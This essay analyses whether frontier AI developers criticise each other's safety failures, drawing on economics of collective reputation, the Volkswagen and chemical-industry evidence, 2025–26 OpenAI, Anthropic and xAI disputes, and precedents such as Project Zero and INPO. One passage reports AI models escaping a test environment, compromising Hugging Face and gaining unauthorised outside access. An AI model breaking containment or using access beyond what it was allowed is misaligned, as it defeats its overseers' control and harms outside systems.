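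Tirole also showed that a brief scandal can do permanent damage. If the gain from cheating rises sharply for one period, the suppliers who cheat then have bad records and little reason to stop. Buyers cannot tell newcomers from these older suppliers, so they distrust both. If the older suppliers leave slowly enough, the newcomers gain too little from honesty and start cheating too. A short crackdown on cheating had no such lasting effect in the model, though Tirole presented this asymmetry as an example, not a general result.

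Tirole's model fits AI firms only loosely. He had in mind large groups, such as a country's officials or a carmaker's workers, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and they are well known. Suppliers in the model also can't tell buyers about each other's cheating.

Suppliers would raise x, the chance that a buyer finds out, if they could. Silence would lower it. If x fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the largest temptation that an opportunist resists would fall from 4.5 to 1.8. By this reasoning, AI firms that keep quiet about each other to protect their industry's reputation would also weaken each firm's reason to be careful, making the next scandal more likely.

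### Reputation as a commons

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett applied similar logic to whole industries in a 2002 book chapter, *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*. A commons is a resource that many people share and each is tempted to overuse, such as a fishery. As Barnett and King (2008) summarise the argument in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, people judge a company by watching what it does over time. If they can't judge it separately from its rivals, one company's conduct changes what they think of the others, and the companies' shared reputation is a commons that any of them can damage.

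People may also punish firms together because that is easier than finding out who is to blame. The US government could not establish which chemical companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram give three reasons why outsiders lump firms together. The firms use similar technology and management, telling them apart takes expertise and money, and one dramatic disaster can dominate people's impression of the whole group. These reasons all seem likely to apply to frontier AI. Developers build their models by broadly similar methods, and very few customers can inspect how a developer trained or tested its models.

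A shared reputation does not always keep firms quiet, because a critic keeps all the customers it wins but bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. Suppose that exposing a rival's failure earns the critic $50 million and costs the industry $200 million in lost trust, spread evenly over its firms. If there are ten firms, the critic loses only $20 million of that trust and gains by speaking, although the industry as a whole loses. If there are three, it loses about $67 million and does better to keep quiet. A shared reputation should therefore restrain criticism most in industries with few firms, unless a trade association or an unwritten rule restrains firms in industries with many.

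Barnett and King measured how accidents at one US chemical firm affect the share prices of others. They studied 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 that had injured or killed someone. For 735 firms with chemical operations, they compared the share price five days after an accident at another firm with the price they would otherwise have expected. They split the period at December 1984, when a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

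| Period | Effect of an average accident on other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | Share price falls by about 0.3% |
| After Bhopal (1985–89) | Share price falls by about 1.1% |
| After the industry set up its Responsible Care programme (1990–2000) | Negligible |

Over the whole period, the firms that had the accidents lost an average of 1.01%. After Bhopal, an ordinary accident cost a bystander firm about as much as an accident typically cost the firm responsible. Barnett and King excluded Bhopal itself, so the change came from how investors reacted to later, much smaller accidents. If AI had a disaster on that scale, the spillover cost of exposing even a minor failure might rise sharply, and firms might become quieter when the public most wanted to hear from them.

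The study is limited as evidence about whether firms keep quiet about each other. Barnett and King did not examine what chemical companies said about one another. They analyzed share prices, which reflect what investors expect and may differ from what the public thinks, and their statistical models explained only 1–2% of the variation in those prices.

### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

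Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) used the scandal's effect on US sales of the other German makes to study whether one firm's misconduct changes what customers will buy from others.

They combined difference-in-differences with demand estimation. Difference-in-differences compares the change in sales at firms that an event might have affected with the change at similar firms that it should not have affected. This removes the effect of anything that happened to both groups, such as a change in petrol prices. Demand estimation uses people's purchases to estimate how much they value each feature of a car, which lets researchers express a loss of reputation in dollars.

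Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the scandal reduced the value buyers placed on the other German manufacturers' cars by an average of $2,057 per vehicle, and cut those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6% compared with what they would have sold without the spillover. The effect on sales is far larger than the effect of chemical accidents on share prices, though the two are not directly comparable.

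The comparison of sales may overstate the German makers' loss. Some people who gave up on Volkswagen may have bought a Toyota or a Ford, which would raise sales in the comparison group. Demand estimation can help because it accounts for customers moving between brands.

Buyers in this case seem to have grouped carmakers by country. AI companies may likewise share a reputation with only some of their competitors. The public might think of American developers separately from Chinese ones, or of chatbots separately from driverless cars. A developer would then have a reason to keep quiet about firms in its own group but could criticise the others with little risk to its own reputation.

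The Volkswagen study is the best evidence here that a spillover can be large enough to matter to a firm deciding whether to speak up. It does not show that BMW or Mercedes-Benz held back from criticising Volkswagen. They may even have had a reason to criticise it, to persuade buyers that their own cars were different.

### When a rival's failure is good for business

A failure can also send customers to competitors. After an *E. coli* outbreak at Chipotle's restaurants in Seattle, Mexican restaurants close to a Chipotle gained in reputation when the outbreak was prominent in people's minds. Other local restaurants did not. The restaurants that gained were the ones most like Chipotle, so similarity can sometimes make a firm the obvious replacement rather than spread the blame to it.

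The evidence is mixed on whether BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico hurt other oil companies. Yue and Ingram cite a market research firm's finding that the energy industry's reputation index fell by 25% after the spill. But over the years to 2017, BP's reputation was about half what it would otherwise have been, while other oil and gas companies showed no detectable damage to their reputations or share prices. The two results use different measures, and the industry-wide fall may have been brief.

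A rival gains from another firm's safety failure if it picks up more customers from that firm than it loses to fear of the product. For example, a developer with 10,000 business customers that picks up 600 ends up with fewer only if more than 6% of its own leave. A newcomer with 1,000 customers that picks up 200 could lose up to 20% of its own without shrinking. Large, established firms may therefore have more reason to keep quiet than small challengers.

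Spillover should dominate when a failure reveals a danger in something the firms share, and rivals should gain when it reveals one firm's carelessness. *Toward An Input Based Perspective On Categorization* develops this idea for chemical accidents. In its model, the more another company uses the chemical involved, the more investors mark it down. Prior regulatory sanctions on the chemical strengthen the effect.

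An AI model that deceived its users because of a standard training method would cast doubt on every developer that uses the method. A company that failed to publish a promised safety report would mostly damage its own reputation. If a shared reputation keeps firms quiet, other firms are likely to say less about the deceptive model than about the missing report.

Customers also need an alternative. A diner put off by Chipotle can eat next door, but a business that decides AI agents are too dangerous may stop using all of them. New laws likewise usually apply to the whole industry. Yue and Ingram describe how, when one American state banned alcohol, the number of breweries in neighbouring states rose. When too many of the surrounding states banned it, the number of local breweries fell because brewing itself had become less acceptable. AI firms might similarly welcome a competitor's trouble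 with one regulator but fear trouble that spreads to many regulators.

A company that can set itself apart has less to fear from its industry's reputation. Anthropic has tried to do this. On the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it presents its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. If customers accept that Anthropic is different, a competitor's failure should hurt it less, and it should gain more from criticising the competitor. But being better than its competitors does not always protect a company. Activists targeted Nike and Starbucks over working conditions in their supply chains even though, according to Yue and Ingram, both offered better conditions than their competitors. Campaigners may prefer such targets because a responsible company is more likely to give in.

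Firms can also change course under pressure. *Managing Industry Reputation* (Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma, 2008) followed forestry and salmon farming in British Columbia for more than two decades, using 86 interviews and about 6,000 newspaper articles. When environmentalists and indigenous groups attacked clearcut logging, forest companies first paid for a joint $1 million advertising campaign and then founded an association to defend the industry. In 1998, some broke ranks and began to look after their own reputations. Salmon farmers did the same in 2003. Winn and colleagues found that these firms wanted to survive, not only to gain an advantage over competitors. An AI company might likewise defend its industry in a mild crisis and turn on its peers in a severe one.

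### Telling the two explanations apart

If two AI firms never criticise each other, the reason could be their commercial ties or their shared reputation. Comparing several pairs of firms, or the same pair before and after a deal, should help distinguish the two explanations.

| What to compare | If ties cause the silence | If a shared reputation causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Partners and other rivals | The firm is quieter about partners | It is equally quiet about both |
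| Before and after a deal | It falls silent as the deal approaches and may speak again once it ends | The deal makes no difference |
| Types of failure | What matters is how much the criticism would cost the partner | It is quietest about dangers common to all models |
| After a major disaster in the industry | Little change unless the ties change | All firms become quieter |
| When outsiders can rank firms on safety | Partners stay quiet | Silence weakens, first among the safer firms |

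OpenAI and Anthropic would be a useful pair to study because the main commercial ties as of December 2026 include none directly between them, though Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both. If OpenAI and Anthropic criticised each other freely while Google and Anthropic did not, that would suggest commercial ties keep firms quiet. A shared reputation would be the more likely cause if all three were equally silent about each other.

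A researcher could also borrow the method of the Volkswagen study. Suppose a developer commented on five of ten failures at a competitor before investing in it, and on one of ten afterwards. Over the same years, the share of failures it commented on at competitors with no tie to it fell from five in ten to four in ten. An industry-wide change could explain a drop of one in ten, which leaves a drop of three in ten to attribute to the investment. Real numbers would be harder to interpret, because serious failures are rare and differ from one another, and because firms may choose partners they already had no wish to criticise.

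Even with good data, some silence could be explained by either a commercial tie or a shared reputation, because the tie can create the shared reputation. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its Copilot products, so a dangerous flaw in those models could also be a flaw in Copilot. Microsoft would then have a reason to keep quiet about OpenAI in particular, even if it owned no shares in OpenAI and didn't fear retaliation. An outsider couldn't distinguish this from silence caused by Microsoft's investment.

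The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If commercial ties keep firms quiet, regulators could limit investments between competitors or forbid contract terms that prevent criticism. If a shared reputation does, those measures would change little, since a developer with no partners would still fear a backlash against AI. The public would instead need ways to tell firms apart, such as independent tests with published results for each company. These would reduce the harm that one firm's failure does to the reputations of others, but Google, as an investor in Anthropic, would still lose money if Anthropic did.

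## The case that rivals criticise each other anyway

Since mid-2025, researchers and executives at leading AI developers have called their competitors reckless, dishonest and authoritarian, often by name and in front of large audiences. Both explanations above assume that AI firms keep quiet about each other, but the simplest reading of this record is that there isn't much silence to explain. Whether that reading holds depends on what the critics were complaining about and whether they did business with the firms they attacked.

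### Grok 4 and its critics

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what dangers it found. A day earlier, a previous version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Nolan (2025) points out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments. Google and OpenAI had each released a model before its system card was ready, but most leading developers published something. The release was a safety failure in the sense used here because xAI had promised documentation and its peers usually provided it.

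Two researchers at competing companies criticised xAI on X. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" encouraged emotional dependence. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Grok's release "reckless". Both posts appear in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

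The researchers' posts about xAI are the best example of rivals criticising each other, because the researchers worked for direct competitors, named the company and described a specific failure that any reader could confirm. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, some weeks after the release. The posts may have contributed to this, though journalists had also been asking for the card.

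But Barak and Marks wrote as individuals, not for their employers. A company can benefit from a researcher's post without defending it, and can disown the post if it causes trouble. Their willingness to speak is also weak evidence of what a chief executive who knows the company's contracts would do. There was also no known commercial tie to put at risk. Anthropic began renting computing capacity from Musk's companies only in 2026, the same year Musk changed his tone about Anthropic.

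Barak had hesitated even without a commercial tie, writing "I didn't want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor". Barak seems to have worried that readers would take the warning for an attack on a competitor, a different reason for silence from the two discussed so far. Researchers who expect to be disbelieved have less to gain by speaking, which may keep people quiet even at companies that have no dealings with each other.

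### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in December 2020, after negotiations they code-named "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees could leave, how long each would refrain from hiring the other's staff, and whether they could speak ill of each other in public. This account comes from 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *The Atlantic* by Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book. The two companies thus bargained over public criticism before they had competing products.

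OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly restrained for the next five years. OpenAI avoided naming Anthropic, and Anthropic talked mostly about its own principles, according to Goldman (2026) in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*. In May 2025, however, Anthropic put up billboards in San Francisco that described its product as "The one without all the drama", which many people took as a reference to the OpenAI board's attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

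The restraint ended in February 2026, weeks after OpenAI began testing advertisements in a cheaper version of ChatGPT. Anthropic bought Super Bowl airtime for satirical commercials about chatbots that interrupt personal conversations to sell things. The commercials had headlines such as "Betrayal" but did not name OpenAI, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, denied that they were about any other company. Altman called them "clearly dishonest" in a post on X. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reports that he also called Anthropic "authoritarian" and that OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote that the real betrayal was control. These were official statements by senior people, but they concerned a business model. OpenAI had broken no safety commitment, and nobody alleged any harm.

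The dispute over military contracts three weeks later was more directly about safety. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and talks collapsed when the Pentagon insisted on a right to "any lawful use". OpenAI accepted that wording within hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then sent more than 2,000 employees a 1,600-word memo, which leaked. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Amodei called the kind of safeguards OpenAI had accepted "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use.

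The memo gave technical reasons. A model cannot detect whether a human will review its decision before a weapon fires, or whether the data it is analysing came from American citizens. Users can often get round its refusals by lying about the data. Amodei also noted that the Pentagon could change its own rule on human control of weapons at any time. This was a serious argument that a competitor's safeguards would fail, although it was a prediction and Amodei had no incident to report.

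Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect any "careful or considered views". Some of the backlash came from people sympathetic to Anthropic, who pointed out that many of the OpenAI employees he had insulted had signed letters supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. OpenAI tightened its contract to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the original deal had looked opportunistic. The leak cannot have caused the contract change, because OpenAI made it on a Monday and the memo became public on the Wednesday.

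The same memo also attacks a business partner, which is rarer. Anthropic supplied Claude to government agencies through the software company Palantir, which had offered both developers a system meant to block certain uses. Amodei told staff that Palantir had assumed Anthropic merely needed something to placate unhappy employees. He was therefore willing to criticise a partner's approach to safety in writing, but to colleagues rather than the public.

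In a memo leaked in April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI" (Axios, *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*, 2026). Dresser also accused Anthropic of overstating its annual revenue rate by about $8 billion through the way it counted sales shared with cloud companies, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month, Altman dismissed Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release as "fear-based marketing". He also encouraged OpenAI engineers who were mocking Anthropic on social media over a confusing price change.

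At the time, Anthropic was investigating reports that a small group of people had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, which it was withholding because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* describes both this security problem and OpenAI's attacks on Anthropic, but the attacks it describes were on Anthropic's prices, accounts and marketing.

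Staff had been arguing for longer about who should control AI and how much caution a company owes the public. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, wrote on X in 2024 that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he moved to Anthropic that year. His statement is one of the most damaging insider criticisms of OpenAI, but he was speaking as a former employee about work he had seen at first hand. In the 2026 exchanges, by contrast, an OpenAI engineer wrote on X that the company had a more positive outlook than Anthropic, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted the remark approvingly.

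| Date | Speaker | Where | Charge | Specific safety failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Barak (OpenAI) and Marks (Anthropic), as individuals | Posts on X | xAI published no safety documentation for Grok 4 | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, officially | Television | Advertising betrays a chatbot's users | No |
| February 2026 | Altman, as chief executive | Post on X | Anthropic is dishonest and authoritarian | No |
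| Early March 2026 | Dario Amodei, as chief executive | Leaked memo | OpenAI's military safeguards are mostly for show | Partly: weak safeguards, but no incident |
| April 2026 | Dresser, as revenue chief | Leaked memo | Anthropic inflates its revenue and is elitist | No |
| April 2026 | Altman, as chief executive | Podcast | Anthropic uses fear as marketing | No |
| November 2026 | Altman, as chief executive | Conference | Altman does not know whether Anthropic is safe | No |

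Journalists picked these episodes because they were entertaining or important, so the table is not a systematic sample. Even so, the executives attacked competitors' character, finances and advertising much more readily than any particular safety failure. The one clear charge about a particular safety failure came from researchers. The next closest, Amodei's, was in a document he did not publish.

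The last entry shows how mild official criticism of safety can be. An interviewer asked Altman on 18 November whether Anthropic was safe. Anthropic's shares were to begin trading the next day, so criticism could have been especially damaging. Altman said "I don't know", then blamed the race between developers and called for more caution all round, according to Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The harshest public charge that day was in a statement led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

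### How the quarrel bears on the two explanations

OpenAI and Anthropic have no direct commercial tie, so the retaliation cost and the stake cost are both close to zero, and the condition for speaking predicts open criticism. Their quarrel therefore cannot refute the claim that ties discourage criticism. It does show that an AI developer will attack a competitor when it has nothing to lose from that competitor's anger, which makes a tied firm's silence more noticeable.

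The gains were also unusually large. Both companies were preparing to go public, and each hoped to do so first so that it could shape how investors valued the other. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that executives at both pressed their bankers for information about the competitor's plans, and some banks separated their teams to prevent leaks. A firm in that position might criticise a rival even if doing so harmed the firm somewhat.

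OpenAI and Anthropic have criticised each other despite sharing investors. Microsoft and Nvidia have committed money to both companies, and Amazon, already one of Anthropic's largest investors, announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI shortly before Dresser's memo. During the Pentagon dispute, Amodei spoke to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and several of Anthropic's investors wanted to calm the conflict with the government. But neither Jassy nor any other investor is known to have asked Anthropic not to criticise OpenAI.

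The quarrel is harder to reconcile with the simple version of the idea that a shared reputation keeps companies quiet. It fits a narrower version rather well, in which companies hold back on matters where the public can't tell them apart, such as dangers that all advanced models share. The two companies have been gentler with each other about those dangers than about advertising, accounting and a Pentagon contract, where the public can distinguish between them.

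In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, while Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as a public disagreement, but each company mainly defended its own approach, and both signed a joint letter about pacing development. The article doesn't quote either company attacking the other over its incident. One article is weak evidence, but this is what we would expect if the companies shared a reputation.

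Competitors can also help each other during a feud. When the Pentagon dispute was at its worst, Connie LaRossa, who led OpenAI's policy on US national security, said the company was working to have the government's "supply chain risk" label removed from Anthropic. A trade association whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, any of which could one day receive such a label, wrote to the Pentagon with similar concerns.

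Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, asks how much Anthropic and OpenAI can be expected to cooperate on safety when their leaders dislike each other so much, although the two companies have tested each other's models. Goldman also lists failings that the companies might have raised against each other. Anthropic had dropped its promise to unilaterally hold back a new model if it did not yet know how to make it safe, and OpenAI had removed its explicit ban on military uses in 2024. If companies quarrel loudly but seldom about such failings, their quarrels contribute little to peer accountability.

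### Why listeners discount a competitor's warning

A company would profit from calling its competitor dangerous whether or not it was true, so the accusation gives listeners little reason to change their minds about the competitor. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such talk conveys less information the more the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

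Suppose one in five new models has a serious flaw that its developer has hidden. A competitor accuses the developer in 90% of the cases where there is a flaw and 60% of the cases where there is none. Out of 100 models, it makes 18 correct accusations and 48 false ones. The chance that an accusation is true is therefore 18 in 66, or 27%, which is not much higher than the 20% chance that any new model has a hidden flaw.

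Now suppose that outsiders can check the accuser's claims and that a false one would embarrass it, so it accuses only 5% of the sound models. It then makes 4 false accusations and 18 correct ones, and the chance that any given accusation is true rises to 82%. The accuser is more careful because it wants to avoid embarrassment, though it is no more public-spirited than before.

Rivalry can even help when the evidence can be checked. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that when parties with opposed interests can withhold facts but not falsify them, each tends to reveal what the other would rather hide.

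Outsiders could check some parts of the complaint about Grok 4 but not others. Anyone could confirm that xAI had published no system card. Barak and Marks also doubted whether xAI had done proper safety testing, which outsiders could not check. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was advising xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, so readers had only the conflicting claims of interested parties. An anonymous researcher then tested Grok and reported that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails", a finding that others could try to reproduce.

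The two critics also made concessions. Marks acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had problems with their own safety reporting, and Barak named Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as companies that did publish such documents. Barak's praise for four competitors suggests that he wasn't only trying to win customers for OpenAI.

By the same logic, a firm with a commercial tie would be an especially believable critic. If Google published evidence that Claude was unsafe, it would reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic, so listeners could assume it had not done so lightly. That inference is limited because Google also sells Gemini, which competes with Claude. Ties may therefore make criticism both rarer and more informative, but a count of critical statements would capture only the change in frequency.

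People who have left the industry can also be credible, because they no longer have an employer there to please. Former OpenAI employees helped write a letter to investors arguing that xAI's safety record created "unpriced risks" for SpaceX, which had bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares, according to an article posted by Encode, an AI advocacy group. Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit with private donors, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and policy adviser Page Hedley, was one of the letter's writers. Readers might still wonder whether donors or old loyalties influenced them. Hendrycks's work for xAI raises a similar doubt about the Center for AI Safety's attack on Anthropic.

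### Do safety warnings serve the large developers?

Some suspect more broadly that the big American developers warn about AI because warnings are good for business. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that their warnings come just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, are reducing their commercial advantage. Safety laws could be a convenient way to control the market. For instance, a rule requiring expensive tests would take up a much larger share of revenue at a start-up than at a company earning billions, and a ban on releasing downloadable models would remove some competitors altogether.

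Altman makes the same charge against a single company with the phrase "fear-based marketing". A developer that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also saying that the model is very powerful. If the motive is marketing, criticism of a competitor's safety is also advertising, and the public can ignore it.

A company's motive for issuing a warning doesn't determine whether the warning is true. A locksmith who says a door is easy to force wants to sell a lock, but the customer can try the door. The developers have also acted against their commercial interests in ways that are hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems, and it paused work while preparing for a public offering. Anthropic gave up a government contract, and the designation that followed threatened its business with military contractors.

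Costly steps are not conclusive evidence either, because they sometimes attract customers. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms won it many new users, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. The matter should be judged on evidence that someone with no stake in the answer can examine, rather than on which companies seem sincere. Two older industries have found ways to get competitors to produce such evidence.

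### A fixed deadline for flaws in software

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown security flaws in widely used software, including software made by other companies. When its researchers find one, they tell the maker privately and give it 90 days to release a fix. Project Zero publishes the details if the maker misses the deadline, but if the maker meets it, Project Zero waits until 30 days after the fix so that users have time to update. It can extend the 90-day deadline by up to 14 days if a fix is nearly ready, and it allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

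Apple is one of the companies Project Zero reports on most, despite Google's very large commercial tie to Apple. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to court documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google. Ryan Schoen's 2022 review of Project Zero's work from 2019 to 2021 gives these figures for the three companies with the most reports.

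| Maker | Flaws counted | Fixed within 90 days | Missed the deadline and the extra time | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 4 | 69 days |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 4 | 83 days |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 1 | 44 days |

Google's treatment of Apple thus clearly contradicts the claim that a firm with billions at stake will not expose a partner's failures. Google's fixed rule for publishing flaws probably explains much of its willingness to do so. No manager at Google has to decide, flaw by flaw, whether to embarrass Apple, and Apple has little reason to see publication as hostile when Google treats its own products the same way. To stop publication, Apple would have to persuade Google to abandon the policy or make an obvious exception. The reports also contain enough technical detail for other experts to confirm them, so readers don't need to trust Google's motives.

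Microsoft and Apple have both objected to Project Zero's disclosures. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft complained that the decision looked more like a "gotcha" than a matter of principle, and that customers might suffer for it. Google introduced the 14-day extension the following month. In 2019 Project Zero described a set of websites used to break into iPhones. Apple, which had fixed the flaws within days of hearing about them, accused Google of exaggerating the scale of the attack.

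Google also chooses where its researchers look, and the published figures cannot show whether they would look harder at Apple without the search contract. A fix also doesn't protect anyone until it reaches their device, and phone makers can take months to pass on a fix that a chip designer has already supplied. This delay is one reason Project Zero began in July 2025 to announce that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, without saying how to exploit it.

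An AI developer could give a rival the same 90-day deadline used for software flaws, but it would find it harder to produce equally clear evidence. A software flaw is usually either present or absent, and the maker can repair it. A tendency to deceive users may appear in one test and not the next, and retraining may not remove it within 90 days. If a model explains how to make a weapon, a critic cannot safely publish the explanation as proof.

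### Complaints between drug companies

British drug companies complain about each other through a formal procedure. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry has a code on how companies may promote prescription medicines. Since 1993, alleged breaches have been ruled on by the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority, which the association set up to work at arm's length from it. Anyone can complain, but a company must first try to settle the matter directly with its competitor. If that fails, a panel considers evidence from both sides, and either side can appeal to a board with an independent chair. The authority publishes a report of the case.

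The company that loses pays an administrative charge, even if it was the one that complained. Like the 5% in the earlier example, this charge makes a baseless accusation expensive. The panel's ruling then gives doctors more reliable guidance than one company's opinion of another.

Shai Mulinari, Anna Zetterqvist and Juan Merlo examined the system's record in a 2015 study of Britain and Sweden. From 2004 to 2012 the British authority found breaches in 597 cases, more than one a week, and classed 100 of them as particularly serious. Misleading promotion was the most common offence. Some of the cases came from complaints by doctors, members of the public and anonymous insiders, so competitors' complaints account for only part of the total.

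The penalties were tiny, averaging €765,000 a year for the whole industry, or about €51 per €1 million of sales, and some companies repeatedly committed serious breaches. The British authority also depended almost entirely on complaints. Only two cases in the nine years arose from its own monitoring, whereas the Swedish system found nearly half of its cases that way. If competitors had chosen to leave each other alone, the British authority would have had few means of noticing.

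The authority's best-known recent case began with a complaint from outside the companies, by someone who identified themselves as a health professional. It led the association to suspend Novo Nordisk for two years in March 2023 over its sponsorship of weight-loss training for health professionals. The code is also limited to promotion. A company can use it to challenge a competitor's claim that a drug is safe, but a government regulator with access to the trial data decides whether the drug should be on sale.

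Drug companies have many commercial ties, such as licences and joint marketing agreements. The authority's reports identify any company that complains about another, so a researcher could compare how often companies bring cases against their partners and against other competitors. AI has no equivalent record. AI companies criticise each other in posts, interviews and leaked memos, and no body rules on who was right.

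## The case that ties let firms press each other in private

When two British drug companies settle a complaint between themselves, no report appears. If AI companies also argued mostly in private, the public record would understate how far they hold each other to account. Commercial ties might even help them do this. A rival with no tie can only complain, while a supplier, cloud host or investor can ask to inspect a developer's model, set conditions for doing business, and end the relationship if the developer refuses.

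### What a partner can threaten

Suppose a partner privately asks a developer to fix a safety problem. A developer that cares only about profit will agree if

F < qV

where F is the cost of the fix, q is the chance that the partner will otherwise cut the tie, and V is what the tie is worth to the developer. In the invented example used earlier, a supply tie was worth $1.9 billion to the firm that depended on it. If the supplier demanded an extra month of testing at a cost of $40 million, the firm would agree as long as it saw more than a 2.1% chance of losing the contract.

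The dependence that kept that firm quiet about its supplier's failures also gives the supplier leverage over it, so most of the pressure comes from the supplier. Elon Musk, for example, has claimed a right to take back the computing power that SpaceX rents to Anthropic.

An equity stake discourages an investor from exposing a failure but gives it a reason to prevent one. If an accident would cost a developer $10 billion, a 14% owner would lose $1.4 billion. An inspection that cut the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 3% would be worth $28 million a year to that owner. But the owner loses money only if somebody finds out about the accident. If half of all accidents stayed hidden and cost the developer nothing, the inspection would be worth $14 million a year. Private pressure from investors is therefore weakest on the failures that outsiders are least likely to discover.

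### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The best precedent for private pressure comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Executives at other utilities feared that one more accident could destroy the industry, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of the institute, Rees called its success surprising. Fear for their shared reputation gave the utilities a reason to correct each other in private, even though the same fear gives firms a reason to keep quiet in public.

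Utilities oversee INPO, but they also gave it the authority to press any one of them to change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this combination unique. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says INPO's 27 members helped write its performance standards and then committed to meeting them.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant watching how people work. The team is hard to fool because its members know the job. INPO executive Jeff Place explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that INPO also follows data on equipment, power output and unplanned events between visits. When INPO finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement" for the plant to act on.

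INPO also grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and gives the grade to the utility's chief executive in confidence. The public never sees the grades, but at an annual meeting INPO's president goes through them in front of all the chief executives. Those with poor grades have to explain themselves to peers whose own companies could suffer from their mistakes.

Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They jointly own a company that insures their plants against damage and shutdowns, and it considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the responsible plant's liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. Of the arrangements at INPO, this mutual insurance comes closest to a commercial tie. It exposes each owner to the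 other plants' losses, and because owners cannot avoid those losses by keeping quiet, they have good reason to inspect each other's plants.

Even so, private pressure could fail for years. INPO repeatedly told Philadelphia Electric that it was running its Peach Bottom plant badly, and the company did little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After that, the company could no longer easily ignore INPO's criticism. INPO sent it a scathing letter about its management, and the president and the chief executive soon left.

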